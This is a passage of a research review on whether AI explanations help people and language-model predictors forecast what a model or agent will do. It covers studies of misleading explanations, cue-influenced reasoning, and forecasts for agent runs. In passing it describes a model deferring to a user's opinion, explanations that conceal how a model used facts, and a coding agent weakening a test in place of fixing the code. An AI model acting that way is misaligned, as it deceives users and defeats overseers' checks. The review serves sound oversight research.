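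In one case, GPT-5.2 expected a saleswoman to leave her job because she was new to the company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also expected her to leave, but stressed that her pay was low and her job junior for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had more education and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 now expected her to stay, while Claude still expected her to leave. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they read that model's explanation, and wrong when they read the other model's.

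On average the difference was much smaller. The target's own explanation raised NSG by 4.3 points more than another model's for the GPT-5 family, 3.0 for Qwen 3, 2.7 for Gemini 3, 2.3 for Claude 4.5 and 1.7 for Gemma 3. Accuracy could rise by at most a little under 30 points, so these differences amount to between half a point and just over one point of accuracy. Explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

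Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning a model has information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage could come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which it can draw on when explaining itself. But the Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning, and predictors still did slightly better with those models' own explanations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept an advantage with reasoning turned off.

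*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, casts doubt on whether models can introspect in this way, arguing that a model produces an explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. The swap test is compatible with this view. A model that tends to treat short service as a warning sign will answer accordingly, and it will probably mention short service when it writes about the same employee, even if it hasn't inspected how it reached the answer. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour better than another model's explanation would, because the same habits produced the explanation and the behaviour.

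The swap test also compares the target's explanations with a weak alternative. The other model was explaining its own answer, not the target's behavior, and it hadn't seen how the target handled any other case. An observer who studied a few dozen of the target's answers might write a more useful explanation than the target does, and the test can't rule this out.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

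Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. For the ten models in the table, this happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, and most often with the smallest models. For GPT-5.2 the figure was 7.7%, while the predictors' average error rate was about 18%. Cases in which all five predictors were wrong therefore account for roughly two-fifths of the wrong forecasts, so an overseer who asks several models for a forecast can't assume it is right because they agree.

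In one of these cases, a car dilemma, GPT-5.2 argued against actively intervening but swerved once the researchers swapped the genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same principle and also switched to swerving. A careful human reader would have made the same mistake as the five predictors, because the principle is clear and applies equally to both versions.

Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models generally conceal biases, although this looks like a case of it. They compared how often explanations misled everyone when a given feature changed and when it stayed the same. In the income data, changing race, sex or age made no difference, but misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, which are more relevant to the task. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when the counterfactual changed whether the patient had radiation therapy.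 The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts.

Individual cases can still be worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000 in 1994, citing her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job. Its explanation of the first answer discussed the gender pay gap but not race or marital status. But race and marital status both differed between the two questions, and Claude answered each question only once, so the case doesn't show which feature mattered or whether the answers were stable.

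The 6% to 15% includes every case where all five predictors were wrong with the explanation, including some they would have gotten wrong without it. Other cases may be due to inconsistent answers from the target.

### Feature attributions and written rationales

A feature attribution identifies the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared attributions with explanations the target wrote itself. The researchers identified the influential parts by changing pieces of a Wikipedia passage and measuring how the target's answer changed. They put the top result into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", so that the predictor, GPT-5-mini, read ordinary text in every condition. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct forecasts across 1,204 pairs of questions.

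| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and its key words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

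Rewording the attribution made it more fluent but much less useful than quoting the sentence. Using the top three sentences instead of the top one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. DeepSeek-R1, a second predictor tried on Llama's explanations, also gained most from the chain of thought.

The ranking may not hold for other tasks. Mayne and colleagues got the opposite result for written explanations on their records and dilemmas. For the Qwen 3 models, the short explanation in the final response had a higher NSG than the raw chain of thought. The chain of thought averaged 722 words against the explanation's 135, and its length may have made the deciding factors harder to find.

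How much an explanation can improve prediction also depends on how hard the target is to predict without it. The small gains that Poché and colleagues found with text classifiers were clearest when the classifier had to separate similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Predictors without explanations were less accurate on this task than on others.

Some tools look for explanations inside the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on odd behaviour found in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to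 change the behaviour.

None of the tools, which describe a model's internal activity in words, improved the forecasts made by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The descriptions nearly always mentioned the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour being predicted. But when Karvonen and colleagues checked one of the tools, they found that its descriptions identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The predictor therefore had to guess the cause, as it would have from the conversation alone.

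### Summaries and medical advice

Nobody can forecast the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore scored the content. They split each explanation into separate points. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event and quotations, a reader will expect both in its summary of any other article that contains them. Precision is then:

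precision = expected points that appear in the new output / all expected points

Human annotators found 81% to 89% of the expected points in GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries, but only 51% to 59% in its answers to patients' questions. A larger test covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator. Precision was 66% to 93% for summaries and 46% to 66% for medical answers. In the human evaluation, explanations of summaries also applied to a wider variety of inputs, with a generality of about 0.5, compared with 0.2 to 0.26 for explanations of medical answers.

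Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models are better at describing a skill than how they apply knowledge. A model can summarize every news article in much the same way, whereas medical advice can depend on one detail. In their example, a person who gets chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the advice might be to stop taking it.

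The summary scores probably overstate what explanations contribute, because the study had no baseline without them. Most news summaries mention the key event, so readers could have expected many of the points anyway. The medical scores are also less reliable because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the news explanations, and only 52 of the 90 medical counterfactuals contained every detail that the explanation relied on.

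### Training models to write more predictive reasoning

If a predictor can score explanations, developers can train a model to get better scores. Pres and colleagues propose this as a training objective, and Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied it to the reasoning that models write before they answer. Their main tests use cues, which are remarks that push the target towards an answer. The method has five steps:

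1. Insert a cue into a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The counterfactual is the same question without the cue.
2. Run the target on both versions and keep its reasoning from the one with the cue.
3. Have a predictor read that reasoning and forecast the target's answer without the cue. The reasoning passes if the forecast is right. The predictor also makes a forecast from the target's answer alone, as a baseline.
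4. Have an untrained copy of the target rewrite reasoning that failed, so that it openly states the cue's influence. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that passes.
5. Train the target towards reasoning that passed and away from reasoning that failed, then repeat from step 2 for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the calculation stable, the training minimizes this loss:

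loss = −R × log p(passing text) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(failing text))

Here p is the probability that the target produces a given piece of reasoning and its answer, and R is the example's weight. R is 5 when the reasoning changed a forecast from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the target learns most from these examples.

In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, answered no and reasoned that eating the donut was a minor matter. After training, it still answered no, but wrote that it would normally answer yes and added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". The training rewards a model for admitting that it deferred to the user, and isn't designed to stop it from deferring.

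Accuracy would be a poor measure of success here. The cues that Hase and Potts kept for testing changed gpt-oss-120b's answer only 16% of the time, so a predictor that always said "no influence" would be right in 84% of cases. They use the G-mean instead:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognized)

Always predicting "no influence" would give a G-mean of zero. Training raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On one of those four, the predictor detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

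Hase and Potts found that training with rewriting was much faster than with reinforcement learning alone, in which the target writes eight versions of its reasoning and learns from the scores. With rewriting, the G-mean reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach that level. On cues that were not in the training data, rewriting reached 81%, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning alone.

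The method helped much less with general counterfactuals, where a language model wrote a related question instead of removing a cue. The predictor's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, it rose because the target's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. On the other two, the reasoning's own contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and from 1.5 to 3.0. There was no improvement on MMLU. Karvonen and colleagues cite the difference between the 35-point gain with cues and the 2-point gain here as evidence that tests with planted hints may overstate how well a method works in general. They are probably right, but the first gain is in G-mean and the second is in accuracy, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

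The success with cues did not extend to cues against an answer, such as a code comment that marks an option as incorrect. In an experiment with Qwen3-235B, training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, even though the researchers had trained the model on the same cues they tested. The model learned the training examples perfectly but failed to apply them to new questions.

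Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between cues and general counterfactuals. Another of their experiments suggests why general counterfactuals are difficult. They put the cue in the counterfactual, so the target had to describe how a cue it hadn't seen would affect its answer. The target guessed at the cue, for instance explaining how it would treat a comment marking the right answer when the counterfactual contained a professor's opinion. With general counterfactuals, too, the target may be unable to tell which feature of the question will change, and therefore what it needs to explain.

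## Using people or language models as predictors

Recent prediction scores come mostly from language models, although a person may have to oversee the system. The main argument for using models is cost. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of text classifiers in 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and prompt. GPT-4o-mini made the predictions for about $7 in total.

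Human forecasts take far more work to collect than forecasts from language models. Chen and colleagues accepted only crowd workers who got at least 9 of 11 questions right in a qualifying exam. They also answered the workers' questions over Slack and had three people judge every counterfactual.

The argument for using people is that their forecasts are the ones that matter if they will be reading the agent's explanations. But if a language model will monitor the agent and a person will see only the model's alerts, the model is the overseer. The tester should then use that model as the predictor, with the same prompt it will have when deployed.

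### How closely models agree with people

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 75% of questions and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5. The table gives the results for the study's two tasks.

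| Pair of raters | StrategyQA | Choosing the more helpful reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. On the second task, it agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that its judgments were less noisy. They used GPT-4 in place of people for that task, so the 89% precision they reported there is based on GPT-4's predictions, some of which were of its own answers.

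The StrategyQA result is good evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for people on that task. The other result is much weaker evidence, because people hardly agreed on what the explanations implied (a kappa of 0.265). All the raters also saw the explanations, so neither result shows whether reading one helps people and GPT-4 equally.

A predictor can be useful even if its accuracy differs from people's, as long as it identifies which explanations help them. Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), trained small machine-learning models to do this, a method called SimEvals. In one test, the predictor had to predict whether a target's output would rise if one of its input numbers increased. The table compares predictors trained on 16 examples with people who had answered 15 practice questions, with 20 people for each row.

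| Explanation | Trained predictor (%) | People (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 94.5 | 69.4 |
| SHAP | 52.5 | 41.4 |
| GAM | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| None | 55.6 | 48.6 |

LIME was the only method that helped either group. The sign of each weight in its linear model indicates which way the output should move, whereas SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. A tester who had run only the trained predictors would have correctly chosen LIME for the human study, but would have expected people to be right far more often than they were. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against treating the predictor's accuracy as an estimate of human accuracy, and say that small differences between explanations may not carry over to people. They recommend using trained predictors to decide what to test on people.

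In another of their tests, the trained predictors reached 100% with LIME, compared with 81.9% for the students in Hase and Bansal's experiment. This comparison is less useful because only the trained predictors had an explanation of each case they were predicting.

### The same test with people and with models

Hong and Roth tested both people and language models as predictors on StrategyQA. Their 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often, though only two knew much about research on explaining them. The researchers chose 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and paired each with seven follow-ups. Participants made forecasts before and after reading GPT-4's explanation, each time rating their confidence from 1 to 5 and writing a sentence or so about their reasons.

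After people read the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct forecasts out of 700, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time. Still, an overseer who feels much more confident after reading an explanation may be hardly any better at predicting the system.

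Measured accuracy rose far more for the language models, by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 points for GPT-4.1, averaged over explanations from three targets. Much of this gain came from making forecasts more often. The models could decline to forecast, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to guess. GPT-4.1 made a forecast for 64% of the follow-ups before reading GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanation and for 81% afterwards, averaged over the seven sets.

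The next table shows how much the scoring rule affects the results. The last row is calculated as if GPT-4.1 had been right on half the questions it declined to answer.

| Predictor and scoring rule | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, who always guessed | 61.4 | 63.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1, declining counts as wrong | 54.0 | 69.9 | 15.9 |
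| GPT-4.1, only the questions it answered | 84.0 | 85.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, a coin toss when it declined | 72.0 | 79.3 | 7.3 |

The coin-toss row is the fairest comparison with people, and it cuts GPT-4.1's gain by more than half. The row above it is harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 answered more questions after reading the explanation, and the additional questions were probably harder. The comparison is still rough because people forecast only a sample of the questions, and their figures combine chains of thought with explanations that GPT-4 wrote after answering.

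People and models also made different forecasts. GPT-3.5 gave the same yes-or-no forecast as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 averaged 57% both with and without them, so the stronger predictor was no closer to people than the weaker one. If chance agreement was about 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, far below the 0.486 that Chen and colleagues found. This is probably because Chen and colleagues asked what an explanation implied and let raters answer that it implied nothing. Hong and Roth's volunteers had to pick yes or no even when they had no idea, and two people guessing at random would also disagree half the time.

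Explanations also helped people and GPT-4.1 on different questions. People gained most when the follow-up added supporting facts, but GPT-4.1 gained only 1 point there from GPT-4's chain of thought. It gained 15 to 21 points on the follow-ups that language models had written, where explanations hardly helped people. The human samples were small, but a tester who used GPT-4.1 to find the questions where explanations help people most would probably have chosen the wrong ones.

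The participants' comments suggest why explanations sometimes didn't help. Participants did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up, but a vivid detail could mislead them. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same two researchers, uses language models as predictors and does not establish when the models' scores match those of human predictors.

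### Predictors that solve the task themselves

In *ConSim*, the targets were text classifiers, including one that reads a short biography and names the person's occupation. The explanations listed concepts that the classifier seemed to use, each described by a few words. When GPT-4o-mini could see the names of the occupations, these explanations made no measurable difference to its predictions of the classifier's answers. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the biographies itself, so they replaced the occupation names with labels such as "Class_0" for "Surgeon". The explanations then clearly helped.

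GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order, which suggests that the ranking wasn't specific to one model. But the researchers acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank the methods similarly.

In 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the experiment with other predictors and found a problem with each version. They chose the test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half:

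score = ½ × (agreement where the classifier is right) + ½ × (agreement where it is wrong)

A predictor that always gives the correct label scores 0.5, because it agrees with the classifier on the half of the examples the classifier got right and on none of the half it got wrong. Predictors given only a task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even with perfect agreement on the first half, a score of 0.7 requires agreement on at least 40% of the classifier's errors, so these predictors must have made many of the same mistakes independently. Presumably some texts are ambiguous enough to mislead almost any reader.

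Adding examples and explanations changed few forecasts. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described its concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", the American dental degree. Another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted against the label "dentist". A person would learn much more from the first description, but both methods scored an average of 0.712.

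Poché and colleagues also told the predictors explicitly to simulate the classifier, which generally lowered their scores. They conclude that the predictors mostly relied on their own knowledge of the task. The results fit this conclusion but don't prove that the predictors ignored the explanations, some of which may have contained little useful information. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did no reasoning before they answered. Stronger models might follow an explanation more closely, though they also have more knowledge of their own to rely on.

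The second problem appeared when the researchers hid the class names. They wrote a deliberately useless explanation in which each concept was just the name of a class. It revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" but contained nothing about how the classifier recognizes surgeons, yet it scored higher than every real method. With the names hidden, an explanation could score well just by revealing what the labels meant. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't fully fix this, because a predictor that reads "operating theatre" can still infer that Class_0 means "surgeon".

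### People who expect the system to think as they do

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people who know nothing about an AI system expect it to decide as they would. To test this, they showed participants 89 photographs and asked which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. The classifier had chosen the true label for only 34% of the photographs, but without explanations, participants guessed that it had chosen the true label 73% of the time.

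Other participants also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier. According to the theory, people compare this map with the one they would have drawn themselves for each label, and update their first guess by Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x), summed over both labels c′

Here x is the picture, e is the map and c is a label. P(c | x) is the person's belief, before seeing the map, that the classifier chose c, and p(e | c, x) is higher the more the map resembles the person's own explanation for c. If the person initially thinks there is a 70% chance that the classifier answered "toaster" and a 30% chance that it answered "quill", and the map is four times as likely under "quill" as under "toaster", the new probability of "quill" is (4 × 0.3) / (4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7), or 63%.

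The researchers measured first guesses in the group without maps, and asked further participants to mark the regions they thought mattered for each label. From these they calculated how often people with maps should predict the classifier correctly on each picture. The calculated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.86. The maps raised people's predictive accuracy by about 14 percentage points where the classifier was wrong, and lowered it by about 3 points where the classifier was right. On 33 of the 89 pictures, people did worse with the map than without it.

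The 73% could also mean that participants assumed the classifier was accurate, without supposing that it thought like them. The experiment can't distinguish between these two assumptions, because people find the pictures easy and their own answer is nearly always correct. Either assumption would make an overseer slow to expect errors.

Yang and colleagues didn't test written explanations, which may encourage projection even more. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes research in which people attributed human-like minds to AI systems on the basis of explanations, especially explanations in natural language. Both computer science students who were studying AI and people without that training did this, so technical knowledge may not protect an overseer from it.

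### Choosing cases, controls and predictors

People and models both tend to forecast the answer they think is right, so Poché and colleagues recommend including many cases that the target gets wrong. The tester should then report accuracy separately for the target's right and wrong answers, because a combined score depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a predictor correctly forecasts 95% of a target's right answers and 30% of its errors. It scores 62.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but about 92% in use if the target is right 95% of the time, even though it still misses 70% of the errors.

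Much of an agent's behaviour involves choices with no right answer. The tester can ask predictors what they would do themselves before asking what the target will do, then separately score the cases where the target's action differed from the predictor's own choice. A predictor that merely assumes the target will choose as it would will get nearly all of those cases wrong.

Poché and colleagues also recommend a control that reveals only the label. If a real explanation doesn't improve predictions more than this control does, the improvement may be due to label leakage. For the coding assistant, a comparable control would keep the announced edit to auth.py in its note but remove the reason. If predictors do equally well with the shortened note, the stated reason isn't helping them.

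They also recommend using several predictors, preferring the more capable ones, and reporting each one's results separately. An average could have hidden that one of their four, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern seen in the other three. The size of the gain can also differ between predictors even when the ranking doesn't. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Llama-3-8B's chain of thought raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points but DeepSeek-R1's by only 17.9. All predictors should have the same options, so if some can decline, the tester should let all of them decline and report how often they do.

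The remaining recommendations are to choose new or difficult tasks that a predictor can't easily solve from general knowledge, and to repeat the test until the estimates are stable. A single run in the original ConSim design had 20 test cases, so one changed forecast moved the score by 5 points. Poché and colleagues pooled runs into groups of 100 forecasts. They also advise reporting each effect's size as well as its statistical significance.

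Even a careful test with models should be checked against forecasts from the people who will oversee the agent. If engineers will review the coding assistant's work, engineers should forecast a random subset of the same cases under the same rules as the models. Giving the explanations to only half of the engineers avoids showing anyone the same case twice, but it requires more engineers. The subset also can't be too small, because with 100 forecasts and an accuracy of about 70%, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±9 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gains researchers have measured.

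The tester should compare how much people and models gain from an explanation, as well as how often they agree, because two predictors can agree on most cases without benefiting equally. The tester should also record the engineers' confidence, in case it rises much faster than their accuracy, as it did for Hong and Roth's volunteers. If the engineers gain much less than the models, the tester should use the engineers' gain to decide how far they can rely on the explanations. The models' scores can still help the tester choose which explanations to try on the engineers next.

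## Predicting the next action and the rest of a run

An agent makes many decisions in one run, so a tester has to choose what the predictor should forecast. For the coding assistant that is looking into the failing login test, the choices include:

- the exact action, such as which lines of auth.py it will change
- the type of action, such as editing source code, running the test or searching the logs
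- whether it will cross a named limit, such as changing a test file at any point in the run
- the end state, such as whether the login test passes and which files have changed

The tester also has to choose how far ahead the predictor must look. These choices can affect the score as much as the explanation does.

### What to forecast

A predictor can be right about the end state and wrong about every step before it, because there are usually several ways to fix a bug. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, point out that agents with similar success rates can follow different sequences of actions. They compared 100 language models by measuring how much probability each one gave to the actions in a shared set of recorded runs. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, they found similarities in behaviour that success rates and model size didn't account for.

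Explanations may also help more with predicting an agent's goal than with predicting its next action. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) had five language models explain the behaviour of simulated cars in ten driving scenarios. The models could query a simulator about, for example, what would have happened if another car had turned. A separate language model then used the explanations to predict where the car was heading and what it would do next. For four of the five models, predictions of the goal were 23% more accurate than with simpler explanations, while predictions of the next action improved or stayed about the same. No people made predictions, so it isn't clear whether human readers would show the same difference.

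Exact actions are often too detailed to be worth forecasting, such as the steering angle at each of the driving simulator's 20 updates a second. Gyevnár and colleagues therefore grouped the actions into named manoeuvres, such as changing lanes, each with conditions for when it can start and when it ends. A tester could do the same for a coding agent, but actions that differ in ways that matter to the overseer have to go in different groups. If "edit a file" is one group, a predictor who expects a change to auth.py will get full credit when the agent rewrites the test instead.

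A forecast of whether the agent will cross a limit doesn't need most of this detail, because it doesn't matter when or how the agent crosses it. But crossings may be rare, and accuracy is then as poor a measure as it was for the cues that Hase and Potts tested. The tester should instead report what share of the crossings the predictor predicted and how often it raised a false alarm. If an agent changes a test file in 2% of its runs, the tester would need about 2,500 ordinary runs to collect 50 crossings. Situations that encourage the agent to cross the limit would produce 50 crossings in fewer runs, but the tester couldn't use them to estimate how often crossings happen in normal use.

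### How far ahead to forecast

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of forecast on agents that move coloured blocks around a grid. In single-step prediction, the predictor sees everything up to the present and forecasts the next action. In multi-step prediction, it sees the same history but continues the forecast ten steps further, without seeing what happens in between.

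Small error rates compound over a long forecast. If a predictor gets each action right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n actions in a row right with probability pⁿ. A predictor that is right 95% of the time would therefore get a whole 20-step run right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Accuracy per step (%) | All of 5 steps right (%) | All of 20 steps right (%) | All of 50 steps right (%) |
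| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 59 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 95 | 77 | 36 | 8 |
| 99 | 95 | 82 | 61 |
| 99.5 | 98 | 90 | 78 |

In practice, errors probably cluster in the difficult runs. Suppose that a predictor gets every step right in half of the runs, which are routine, and 90% of steps right in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it gets 56% of 20-step runs completely right. With the same average, it could get no runs completely right, if every run contained exactly one error, or 95% of them, if all the errors fell in one run out of twenty. The tester should therefore count the runs that the predictor got completely right, rather than calculate that number from the accuracy per step.

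The predictor's task is easier if it sees the result of each action before making the next forecast. Suppose it expects the coding assistant to check the server's clock, but the assistant edits auth.py. The predictor has made one mistake, but this doesn't make its later forecasts wrong, because it can base the next one on the edit. At 95% accuracy per step, it will make an average of one mistake every 20 steps.

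A predictor that has to forecast the whole run at the start can't correct itself in this way. It also has to forecast how the world will respond to the agent. What the assistant does after its edit depends on whether the test passes, which the predictor may be unable to tell in advance. Accuracy will then fall with each further step, so a predictor that scores 95% when it sees every result could get far fewer than 36% of whole runs right when it forecasts them at the start.

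The right test depends on when the overseer can intervene. An overseer who approves each action before the agent takes it only needs to predict the next step. If the overseer starts the agent in the evening and checks the results in the morning, they need to forecast the whole run, although predicting the end state and a few limits may be enough.

Long forecasts are harder to score when runs differ in length, so Jha and colleagues used only single-step prediction in their second environment, a household simulator. They had the predictor forecast the second-to-last action, since the last is always the same. A tester could instead report accuracy at one, five and ten steps ahead, along with how many runs lasted for each number of steps. The later figures will come only from the longer runs, which may be harder to predict for other reasons.

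A less detailed forecast may be more useful for predicting many steps ahead. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a language model to predict the rest of a web agent's run, including whether it will succeed, fail or get stuck in a loop. The prompt calls for a few sentences that leave out individual clicks and are more cautious about the later part of the run. To score such a forecast, a tester would have to break it into separate claims and check each one.

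### Partial credit for near misses

When an agent has many possible actions, nearly all exact predictions may be wrong. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people predict an agent's moves in a game similar to tic-tac-toe. The board had 36 squares, and a player needed four in a row to win. Ten people got the first prediction right. Three got the second right and three got the third right, about what random guessing would produce. On the fourth, the agent had an obvious winning move, and 80 people predicted it.

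Each of the eight groups of participants saw a different combination of three charts showing how the agent had scored each square, with one group seeing no charts. With exact scoring, the groups did not differ significantly, as one would expect when almost everyone is wrong or almost everyone is right.

Koujalgi and colleagues therefore gave partial credit based on the agent's own scores. If â is the agent's action, a is the predicted action and V is the value that the agent assigns to an action, then:

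loss in value = V(â) − V(a)

loss in rank = rank of a − rank of â, where rank 1 is the agent's favourite action

On the first prediction, the agent valued its best square at 0.2118 and its second best at 0.2009, so someone who picked the second best had a loss in rank of 1 and a loss in value of only 0.0109. On the second prediction, the same mistake also gave a loss in rank of 1, but the loss in value was 0.0427, about four times as large, because the agent preferred its best square more strongly.

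The researchers also gave letter grades based on rank, with an A for any of the agent's top four squares. On the second prediction, 62% of the participants chose the same wrong square and got an A. If almost everyone gets an A, the test again can't distinguish the groups. Only the first prediction produced a useful spread of scores. On that prediction, a group that saw two of the charts was off by an average of 15.4 places, compared with 10.6 for the group that saw none and 5.1 for the best group. This was the only significant difference with partial credit (p = 0.04), and it could easily be due to chance because the researchers ran several tests.

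Most language-model agents don't assign a value to every possible action. A tester who can see the model's probabilities could use them to rank candidate actions. Otherwise, the tester could restart the agent from the same point many times and count how often it takes each action.

Partial credit of this kind can hide the mistakes that matter most to an overseer. If the coding assistant is almost equally likely to fix the code or to weaken the test, a predictor who expects the fix loses little credit when the assistant weakens the test. Koujalgi and colleagues mention that researchers can also group actions by what they look like, such as all jump shots in basketball, or by what they lead to, such as all shots worth two points. For a safety test, it makes more sense to group actions by their consequences and to give no credit for a forecast that misses a harmful action.

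### How much an agent's runs differ

An agent's randomness limits how well anyone can predict a single answer, and in a run it can affect every step. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of taking its most likely action at each of 20 steps. It will do so at every step in only 67% of runs, so even a predictor that knew these probabilities exactly couldn't forecast the full sequence more often than that.

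Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this variation by running six language models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The models could use ten simulated tools to do things such as search emails or create calendar events. Each tool always gave the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models.

The study measured the order of tool calls separately from their arguments, which are the details that an agent fills in, such as an email's recipient and text. For two runs:

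tool sequence similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other / length of the longer sequence)

If one run looks up a contact and sends an email, and another searches the inbox before doing the same two things, one edit separates them. The longer sequence has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. For two calls at the same step:

argument consistency = arguments with the same value in both calls / all distinct arguments across the two calls

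Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different text share two of four distinct arguments, which gives 0.5. Both measures are averages over all pairs of runs.

| Type of task | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Combining several tools | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Finding information | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Calculation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |

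Overall, tool sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency was 0.69. A predictor is therefore more likely to forecast correctly which tools an agent will use than the arguments it will give them. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, though, because two calls to different tools usually have no arguments in common. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so their exact wording isn't worth forecasting.

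Ambiguous requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", produced the least consistent behaviour. A tester who uses only clear requests will probably overestimate how predictable the agent is for users who write vague ones.

Yagubyan found that argument consistency was unrelated to whether the agent completed its task, and concluded that variation in arguments is harmless. That conclusion makes sense for the wording of a search, but an argument can also be the address that receives a confidential file. Safety testers should identify the arguments that could cause harm and score forecasts of those separately.

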